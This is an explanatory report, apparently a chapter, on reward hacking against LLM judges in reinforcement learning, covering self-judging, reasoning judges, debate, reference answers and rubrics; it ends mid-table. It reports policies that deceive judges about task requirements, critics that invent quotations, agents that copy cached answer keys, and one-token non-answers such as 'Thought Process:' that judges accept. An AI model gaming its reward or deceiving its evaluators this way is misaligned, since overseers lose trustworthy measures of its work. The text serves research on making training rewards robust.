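### Runs in which no hacking appeared

Zhou's main result depends on an answer format that kept the policy's accuracy low. When Qwen3 models could reason at length, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly underrated it. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that policies exploited judges only on hard prompts.

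In one run with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so the small gaps don't mean that it had become good at rejecting them.

The same problem appears without the artificial step of suppressing a model's reasoning. Zhou had a 1.7B model reason normally about recent programming problems, of which it solved about 30%. Choosing among 16 candidate programs per problem by the model's own judgment raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with 26% for the strictest judge alone. The 16% was still 2.4 times the rate expected of independent judges.

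Chance also affects whether training inflates the pass rate. A 12B Gemma model trained on its own verdicts in five runs that differed only in random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, while the other two showed no inflation. A developer who tests a correction with one training run and sees no hacking may therefore have been lucky. A Llama policy that judged itself showed a weaker effect, probably because its judge was strict and accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at the start.

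### Judges that reason before they grade

Making judges think longer might help them reject answers that merely look right. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no exact answer. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, whose scores they used to train smaller Qwen3 judges and later to evaluate the policies. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned to do by imitating the large judge's reasoning.

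The two kinds of judge were about equally good at scoring fixed answers, but they led to very different results as rewards. A 14B judge that scored immediately had an agreement of 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and a 4B reasoning judge had 85.9. Every policy trained on an immediate-scoring judge eventually got top scores from that judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies trained on it still hacked it. Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, improving slowly at first and then very quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

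The answers undermine this apparent success for reasoning. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, and all of them used the same deception. The policy no longer did what the user had asked, and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what the task required and endorsed its own response. The grading prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and adding rules against this particular pattern didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from giving such outputs high scores.

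The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no role in training. GPT-4.1 judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just below the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. Policies that started from two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so the results depend on the starting model.

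In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b did not measure true quality, so its scores can't count as a gold check. The small judges had learned to copy its reasoning and probably copied its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to fool a small judge could also fool gpt-oss-120b. Consistent with this, when reasoning judges had trained only on gpt-oss-120b's scores, without its reasoning, the resulting policies fooled those judges but not gpt-oss-120b.

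For the same reason, the finding that judges with longer reasoning led to better policies calls for caution. The most thorough judge averaged 982 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning and the least thorough 43. Policies trained with the most thorough judge got higher marks from gpt-oss-120b, but partly because of the deception. Raychev and colleagues used a different evaluator for creative writing and found that reasoning judges mostly produced worse policies.

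### A second model that argues against the answer

A panel adds votes and a reasoning judge adds thought, but in both cases the judge sees only what the policy chose to write. Debate training gives the judge an opposing argument as well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried it at Google DeepMind on competition maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward.) One round works like this:

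1. The policy, acting as the solver, reasons in private and then presents a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique of it.
3. A frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. With six of eight votes, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

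The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which solves about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Exact answers served only as a gold-standard check.

With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats several answers to one question as independent. The stability matters more than the gain, because a developer without correct answers to check against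 can't tell when to stop training.

The judge's behaviour helps explain the difference. When it worked alone, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became superficial, while the solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's. With a critic, the judge kept checking solutions step by step. In terms of Zhou's proof, the verdict no longer depends only on how plausible the answer looks, because a good critique can make a plausible wrong answer less convincing. The critic also has to keep learning, since debate did no better than the judge alone in early experiments with frozen critics.

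Not every extra source of evidence had this effect. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, the policy hacked the judge faster than when it scored one solution at a time. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that pairwise training could speed up hacking even with order swapping.

### The critic also learns to fool the judge

Debate has its own form of reward hacking. When critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every round, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The successful runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. The cap is itself a correction for length bias, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

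Changing the critic's prompt did not replace the need for the cap. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Training produced the same nitpicking critic with either prompt, because the critic earned the same reward for winning.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt. Only the solver's first answer matters after training, so a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. This is a fair point, but that condition limits how misleading the critic can be. If the critic could persuade the judge to reject every answer, all solutions would get zero reward and the solver would learn nothing.

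Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver write a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a single critique. Rebuttals probably stop helping if the judge is too weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, studied debate without training and found that it helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

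It is also easier to know that an answer is wrong than to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions well but improved only slowly at persuading the judge to reach the right verdict. This may be one reason why debate was less accurate than training on correct answers.

All of this concerns maths problems with exact answers. Debate would be most useful for tasks without them, such as judging an essay or a research plan, but nobody yet knows whether it works there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful LLM judge as the gold check for such tasks. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b this way, and their 8B policy learned to fool both it and the judge it trained against. A debate experiment on such tasks would therefore need people to read the answers.

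## Reference answers and policies that imitate them

When a judge sees only what the policy wrote, the policy can raise its reward by making wrong answers look right. A reference answer lets the judge check the policy's answer against text the policy didn't write. Developers use references in three ways.

The simplest way to use a reference answer is to check whether the policy's short final answer, such as a number or a name, matches it. The judge only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. But because it checks nothing else, bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer gets full reward.

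For a long answer, such as an explanation or a letter, the judge compares the policy's text with a reference answer. It can check whether the policy's text contradicts the reference or leaves out a main point. But two good explanations can share few words and even few claims, so the judge must decide which differences matter. It has only its own knowledge to check any claim that the reference doesn't mention.

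Developers can also turn the reference into a list of criteria, such as "says that air pressure falls with altitude". The judge then checks the answer against each criterion rather than comparing it with the reference, so the reference's wording and layout no longer affect the score. The policy may instead learn to tailor its answers to the criteria.

### Judges that have the answer and accept an empty one

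In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which matching a short answer failed completely, although it looks like the safest of these uses. They trained a 7B policy on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare each answer with the reference. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and most of the rest announced a solution without giving one. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

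Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such non-answers, along with the question and the correct answer. The non-answers included a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" in four languages and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The questions came from five datasets, three of them in maths.

| Judge | Non-answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one non-answer on one dataset |
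|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (also trained on non-answers) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4's rate was highest for a single blank space on maths problems. An average of 12% therefore obscures individual answers that would earn a policy a lot of reward if it found them.

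A judge can accept a blank response even when its prompt contains the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves, then accept the response because the reference matches their own solution rather than the policy's. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH problems. On open-domain questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this explanation is at best incomplete. Removing the question is also harder to justify there, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

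Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. On a dataset of questions from many subjects, this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K, it raised that model's rate from 87.6% to 95.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6%. That fits the suggested explanation, since a judge that reasons about an easy maths problem will probably solve it. Llama judges mostly improved, though.

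### Retraining the judge on empty answers

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on non-answers labeled as wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually describes a plan without solving anything. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the new examples.

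The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost no non-answers, and the repair barely reduced accuracy. The judge's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, which had trained on the ordinary examples alone. Those examples accounted for most of the drop in the average acceptance rate, cutting it from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the first sentences mainly helped in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

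Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed inputs and didn't train a policy against it, so they don't know whether the repair is durable. New non-answers are easy to find. They searched a large collection of text for sentences similar to the known ones and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to 50% of GSM8K problems. Fine-tuning can also introduce new weaknesses, as it did in one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues studied.

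Later studies, which Gupta and Joshi survey, found the same weakness in other judges. One searched the judge's own likely outputs for phrases to append and got false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, because a policy might never write those phrases. More realistic phrases worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built on Llama and at most 23% of the time on judges built on Qwen and Gemma. The same study trained policies on maths against a judge that had the reference answer and gave yes-or-no verdicts. Ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

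Ordinary code often checks short maths answers better than an LLM judge does. In one comparison in the survey, on 500 MATH problems, an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. False rejections are also less harmful than false acceptances, because they mostly delay learning. On general science questions, though, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers, because those answers can be phrased in many ways.

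A developer can combine a code check with an LLM judge. The code extracts the policy's final answer, rejects the response if it has no answer, and accepts it if the answer matches the reference. The judge handles only the remaining cases, and it sees the extracted answer and the reference but not the rest of the solution. This design prevents a policy from getting a reward for an empty answer or a promising opening alone, but the policy may still find wrong answers that the judge accepts as equivalent to the reference.

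### How a policy learns to resemble references it never sees

A long answer has no final value that code can extract, so the judge has to compare the answer with the reference answer. Any resemblance between the two texts can influence its score.

The policy never sees the references, but its rewards carry information about them. Suppose a single model wrote references for 10,000 prompts, and they tend to have 300 words, three headings and a closing summary. Rollouts closer to that length and format score a little higher on every prompt, so GRPO keeps reinforcing both. A fact that appears in only one reference is reinforced only on that prompt. The policy can therefore learn the features the references share faster than the content specific to each one.

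Reference mimicry means gaining reward by resembling the reference in ways that don't make the answer better. A policy can imitate the references' typical claims as well as their length, layout and vocabulary. If most references on health questions advise seeing a doctor, adding that advice raises the expected reward on every health question, including those where it is useless.

Here is an invented example. The question is why food takes longer to cook on a high mountain, and the reference has 20 words:

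"Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude because the air pressure is lower. Food therefore cooks more slowly."

The policy writes two answers of the same length, and the reward is the share of their words that also appear in the reference.

| Answer | Correct? | Words shared with the reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains because the air pressure is lower. Meals therefore cook more slowly. | no | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
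| Thin air lets a pot boil before it gets as hot as at sea level, so the potatoes need longer. | yes | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |

The wrong answer gets the higher reward because, like the reference, it sounds like a textbook. GRPO would therefore reinforce answers like the first and discourage answers like the second.

An LLM judge would almost certainly detect the word "higher" here. With a harder question it might miss the mistake, and resemblance to the reference can then outweigh the facts even if it has less weight in the score. Suppose the score is a weighted average of agreement with the reference's claims and similarity to its form. A right answer in another style gets 1.0 for claims and 0.2 for form. A wrong answer in the reference's style gets 0.6 for claims, because the judge misses part of the mistake, and 0.9 for form. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The right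 answer wins only if claims make up more than about 64% of the score.

All this assumes that the policy can't read the references. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found answer keys cached in their working environment and scored 100%, although their true success rate was 68%. The agents were part of a system that rewrote prompts, not a reinforcement learning run, but a policy that can use tools during training could do the same. Copying a leaked key is a different failure from mimicry, and the remedy is to store the keys where the policy can't access them.

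### Good form or mimicry

A policy that becomes more like its references may be writing better answers. If the references state units, define their terms and answer the question in the first sentence, a policy that learns to do the same will help its readers. Good references are supposed to teach these habits, and a reward based only on content would miss them.

One way to tell the difference is to change the style of an answer while keeping its content, then score it again. Gupta and Joshi report a test of this kind on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. After a policy had trained against one with GRPO, 43% of its reward gain disappeared when its answers were rephrased. Those models didn't use references, but the same test would work on a judge that does. Rephrasing may also make an answer less clear, so people would still need to compare the original and rephrased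 answers.

A cleaner test is to write a second reference with the same content in a different style and score the policy's answers against both. If the policy gained 20 points against the original reference but only 5 against the new one, most of the gain came from resembling the original's style. To check whether the original style was better, the developer can ask readers which reference they prefer.

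### Rewarding resemblance directly

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, trained policies with resemblance to a reference answer as the entire reward. They found little sign of mimicry, though it should be worst in this setting if it were a serious problem. Their reward was BLEU, an old measure from machine translation. It counts how many of the answer's words and phrases, up to four words long, also appear in the reference, and penalises answers shorter than the reference.

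They trained three small models on 5,000 prompts with GRPO, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a reward model trained on human preferences. They also fine-tuned each model directly on the references. The table shows averages over four benchmarks on which GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuned on references | GRPO with a reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
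|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Random rewards left the 7B Qwen model about where it started and made the 3B model worse, so the gains from BLEU depended on the references. The 7B policy trained on BLEU also scored higher than the other two on an automatic fact-checking measure for two of three question sets, and the two GRPO policies nearly tied on the third. On a benchmark's creative tasks, where copying one reference might do the most harm, the BLEU policy scored 66.7 and the reward-model policy 67.2.

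Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers from the 7B policies. The first rated the BLEU policy's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of cases. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the other policy's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Both were co-authors of the paper, although they hadn't set up the comparison. The result supports little more than rough equality between the two policies.

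The policies picked up one odd habit that did not come from imitating the references. After training on BLEU, the 3B Qwen policy began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The policy trained on the reward model used "Sure!" even more often. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models. Without checking the references, one could easily have attributed the habit to the reward.

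BLEU may work better than expected partly because it is hard to match four-word phrases without saying roughly what the reference says. A similar tone adds little to the score, and a blank answer scores zero, whereas a 72B judge has rewarded blank answers. Earlier attempts to train language models on BLEU often led to unstable training or worse text, and Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and newer training methods. But they trained each policy on each prompt only once, over about 1,250 updates, and a longer run could still go wrong. BLEU is also a poor measure of maths answers, because equivalent expressions may share no symbols.

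Overlap measures also penalise correct answers that leave out unimportant words. Wahi's system compared each passage the agent quoted from a contract with a human reviewer's selection, and accepted it if at least half of the words found in either text appeared in both. It rejected correct passages in which the agent had skipped boilerplate or used an ellipsis. A policy trained on that reward would learn to quote more than necessary.

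How well BLEU predicts human preferences also depends on which model wrote the references. When Chang and colleagues used BLEU to predict which of two answers people preferred, it agreed with them over 72% of the time with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 60.9% of the time with references from a 0.5B Qwen model, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Claude's, probably because they were much longer than the answers. But agreement with human preferences is a weak guide for choosing references, because it had a correlation of only 0.34 with the performance of policies trained on the same model's references.

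### Rewarding the likelihood of the reference

Another approach has the policy write its reasoning, then uses the probability it assigns to the reference answer as the reward, without a judge or a word count. Because that probability depends on the exact text of the reference, this approach could reward imitation even more directly than BLEU does.

*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's words instead of multiplying them, because the average is less sensitive to the reference's choice of words. In its example, one piece of reasoning makes the three words of a reference 1%, 70% and 90% likely, and another makes them 5%, 70% and 90% likely. The first word might be unlikely only because it has a common synonym. Multiplying gives 0.0063 and 0.0315, so the second piece of reasoning scores five times as high. Averaging gives 0.537 and 0.550, which is nearly a tie.

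*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards on short and long answers. On maths problems with short answers, all of them did about as well as rewarding correct answers, or slightly better. For long answers, the raw probability of the reference answer was so close to zero that a policy rewarded with it learned nothing. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) had proposed using this probability as the reward for short answers, where it works.

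The logarithm of the reference's probability did work as a reward on long answers, but only as well as fine-tuning directly on the references. The policy's reasoning also shrank early in training and stayed very short, and preventing this made the results worse. Fine-tuning on references trains a policy to imitate them, so reinforcement learning here seems to have taken more computation to do the same thing. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also base their success measures on the probability of the reference, so these measures can show that the policy's predictions moved closer to the references, but not that readers would find its answers better.

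In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) instead base the reward on how likely the reference is given the policy's answer. An answer with the same meaning in different words can earn partial reward. They report good results in maths and other subjects. The method should reduce the pressure to copy exact wording, though a vague answer compatible with many references might also benefit.

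There doesn't seem to be a direct test of mimicry with an LLM judge. Such a test would need two training runs with the same policy, prompts and judge, but with references that differ only in style. If each policy adopted the style of its own references, and readers found neither style better, that would be evidence of mimicry. If the policies also made more factual mistakes than one trained without references, the mimicry would be harmful. BLEU's good results make a quick collapse less likely, but an LLM judge can respond to similarities that BLEU doesn't measure, such as tone or the order of arguments.

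### A reference the policy has to beat

A developer can also reward the policy for writing something better than the reference. A perfect imitation then earns only a tie, but the policy can still win by exploiting the judge's other biases.

*Echo-N1* (2025) describes training a policy for an emotional-support chatbot against the same 72B reward model in two ways. When the reward was the model's raw score for each reply, the policy began to write ever longer replies after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the probability that the reply beat a good reference, this began after about 4,000. The second reward delayed the hacking by about a third but didn't prevent it. The reference may not account for the whole delay, because the second reward also has a fixed maximum, unlike the raw score.

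That reward model had chosen the better reply in 98% of pairs in a fixed test, compared with 93% for a 32B LLM judge trained for the same task. But in the *Echo-N1* experiments, training was more stable with a judge of this kind, which compared each reply with a reference and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The two runs differed in several other ways, so they don't show how much the reference contributed.

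The reference also has to suit the policy's ability. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a policy trained on long writing tasks soon beat weak references almost every time and stopped improving. With very strong references, the policy rarely won early in training and had little to learn from. References that become harder to beat as the policy improves should help.

Policies may also hedge when they don't have access to what a judge scores them against. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained on a small Qwen judge's scores learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. If a judge compares a reply with one hidden human reply, listing several alternatives raises the chance that one of them is close. Adding a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All of the tricks worked less well with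 Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, which hadn't supplied the reward.

### A judge that answers first

When no reference exists, a judge can produce one by solving the problem itself, but asking it to do so is not enough. Zhou tested a Qwen3-4B judge after self-play training, telling it to solve each problem independently and to reject the policy's answer when in doubt. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It could solve 93% of the problems when it didn't see the policy's answer, so lack of ability doesn't explain these errors.

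Zhou then reordered the judge's output so that the judge had to write its own final answer before making any comparison. The judge still saw the policy's answer, but accepted it only if the two matched. On the same test of 128 problems, its false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. A Llama judge improved almost as much, to 3.5%.

The reason is simple. If the judge really reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the policy. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most

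1 − (judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong)

A judge that works independently of the policy and is 93% accurate should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate should be lower, because each problem has many possible wrong answers. If one in six of the judge's mistakes matched the policy's, the rate would be about 1.2%. The formula can also be used to test whether a judge is independent. A judge that can solve 93% of the problems but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers must be taking its answer from the policy, whatever it was told to do.

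In a stricter version, the judge never sees the policy's answer. It solves the problem itself, and the system compares the two answers. On all 1,319 test problems, this blind judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Zhou used this version as the training reward, so the evidence that the correction survives training applies to the blind judge, not to the judge that can see the policy's answer but solves the problem before grading.

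In three runs of two rounds each, the blind judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while an ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same problems rose from 65% to 89%. Zhou also trained a 12B Gemma policy with Qwen3-4B as the blind judge, and the false-positive rate stayed at around 0.5% in all three runs. This is one of the clearest cases of a correction surviving training, although the runs were short. The blind judge prevented inflation but didn't make the policies more accurate. Training on exact correct answers had raised accuracy by only three points, so there may have been little to gain in this set-up.

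The answer-first judge and the judges that accepted blanks both solve the problem themselves, but they then make different comparisons. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the judges that accepted blanks compared their own solution with the reference and left out the policy's answer. Zhou's method requires the policy's answer to match, so a blank fails. Letting code make the comparison is therefore safest, and the blind version of Zhou's method can do this.

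### When answering first works

The judge must be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this in the best-of-16 programming experiment by having judges commit to their own solution before choosing a program. The table shows the gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate of the chosen programs.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
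| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 |

Having the judge answer first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, and the 14B judge did no better than the 8B judge. In the maths experiments, the judge was far more accurate than the policy, partly because only the judge had room to reason. This advantage disappears when a developer trains a strong policy with a weaker judge.

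Reference answers must also be easy to compare with the policy's answers. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge has to decide whether the policy's program is as good as its own. This may explain why a gap of about 0.23 remained even with the larger judges. Running both programs on the same inputs would compare them better.

The third condition is that the judge and the policy make different mistakes, and training can stop this from being true. The blind judge rewards agreement with its own answers, including its wrong ones. Suppose the judge solves 93% of the problems and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the rest. A policy that learned to copy it perfectly would be right 93% of the time and always get full reward. The false-positive rate would be 100%, because the judge would share every wrong answer the policy gave, but the gap between reward and accuracy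 would be only 0.07. Reward can exceed accuracy by at most the judge's error rate on all problems, and a long enough run might reach that limit.

For essays and advice, there is no final answer to match, but having the judge write its output in a fixed order may still help. Wahi spent six rounds rewriting a rubric to improve a judge of code quality, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output. The test measured agreement with fixed ratings, most of which came from another model. If a judge writes its own essay first and then compares the policy's essay with it, the judge's essay becomes the reference, and the policy could again gain reward by imitating how the judge writes.

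## Rubrics and answers written to satisfy the checklist

When a rubric replaces the reference answer, the policy has no text to imitate. But it can still learn which criteria rubrics usually include, just as it can learn the common features of reference answers it never sees.

### From a checklist to a reward

A training rubric usually belongs to a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, working from a reference answer to each. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question. Each criterion has a weight *w* for its importance, and the judge returns a verdict *g*, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of the *k* criteria that the answer meets:

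*R* = (*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is, though GRPO rescales rewards within each group anyway. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. For these, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer the weight's absolute value if the judge doesn't find the fault.

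In a sum like this, an answer can fail any one criterion and still score points on the others. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous.

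The table shows how two invented answers score on their rubric. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains why that is less than the full correction. The thorough one goes through the patient's blood values and the formula, recommends all 780 mEq, and adds a stock warning about overcorrection.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | no | yes |
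| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | yes |
| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | no | yes |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | avoided | avoided |
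| **Reward** | | **10/23 = 0.43** | **11/23 = 0.48** |

The thorough answer scores higher even though its dose is five times too high. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the answer invalid, but here an answer that fails the essential dose criterion loses only 5 of 23 points. The simpler weights they used in training, based on four categories of importance, also rank the thorough answer first, 0.55 to 0.49.

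### Two failures

The fourth criterion in the table has two parts. A lenient judge might credit the thorough answer for the calculation alone, which would raise its reward to 0.61. That would be a judging failure, where the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet.

But the thorough answer gets the higher reward even when a strict judge applies every criterion correctly. This is a rubric failure, because the thorough answer is worse. An answer can meet every criterion and still be worse than one that misses a few, if it contains false statements or padding that no criterion covers.

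A developer can find judging failures by having a better judge apply the same rubric to the same answers. This won't reveal rubric failures, because the better judge uses the same flawed rubric. To find those, someone has to compare the answers without the rubric.

Better rubrics would help, but some qualities are hard to write down. *JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests that experienced lawyers may recognise persuasive force or strategic judgment but find such qualities hard to list in advance. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe exploiting a rubric as a kind of overfitting, in which the policy adapts to the peculiarities of one rubric out of the many reasonable ones experts could have written for the same prompt.

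### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for both failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, using either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, and either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Three frontier models that had no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judge's verdicts afterwards as a panel.

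Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
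| GPT-OSS-120B | medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model.

Part of the rise might have occurred without any exploitation, because verdicts on borderline criteria flip from one check to the next, and these flips make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But other measurements also point to hacking. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then began to slip, while GPT-4o-mini's reward for the same answers kept rising.

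HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar decline. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy trained on the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues described. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.316.

The panel is also imperfect. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a score (macro-F1) that gives passes and fails equal importance. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80, and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored 75 to 76. Requiring a unanimous panel verdict didn't improve on the individual members' scores. The panel is therefore a reasonable check on the weak judge, but the strong judge may have been right to credit some of the criteria that the panel rejected.

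### What the judges wrongly credited

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and describe the reason for each mistake, then grouped the descriptions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the judge credited |
|---|---|---|---|
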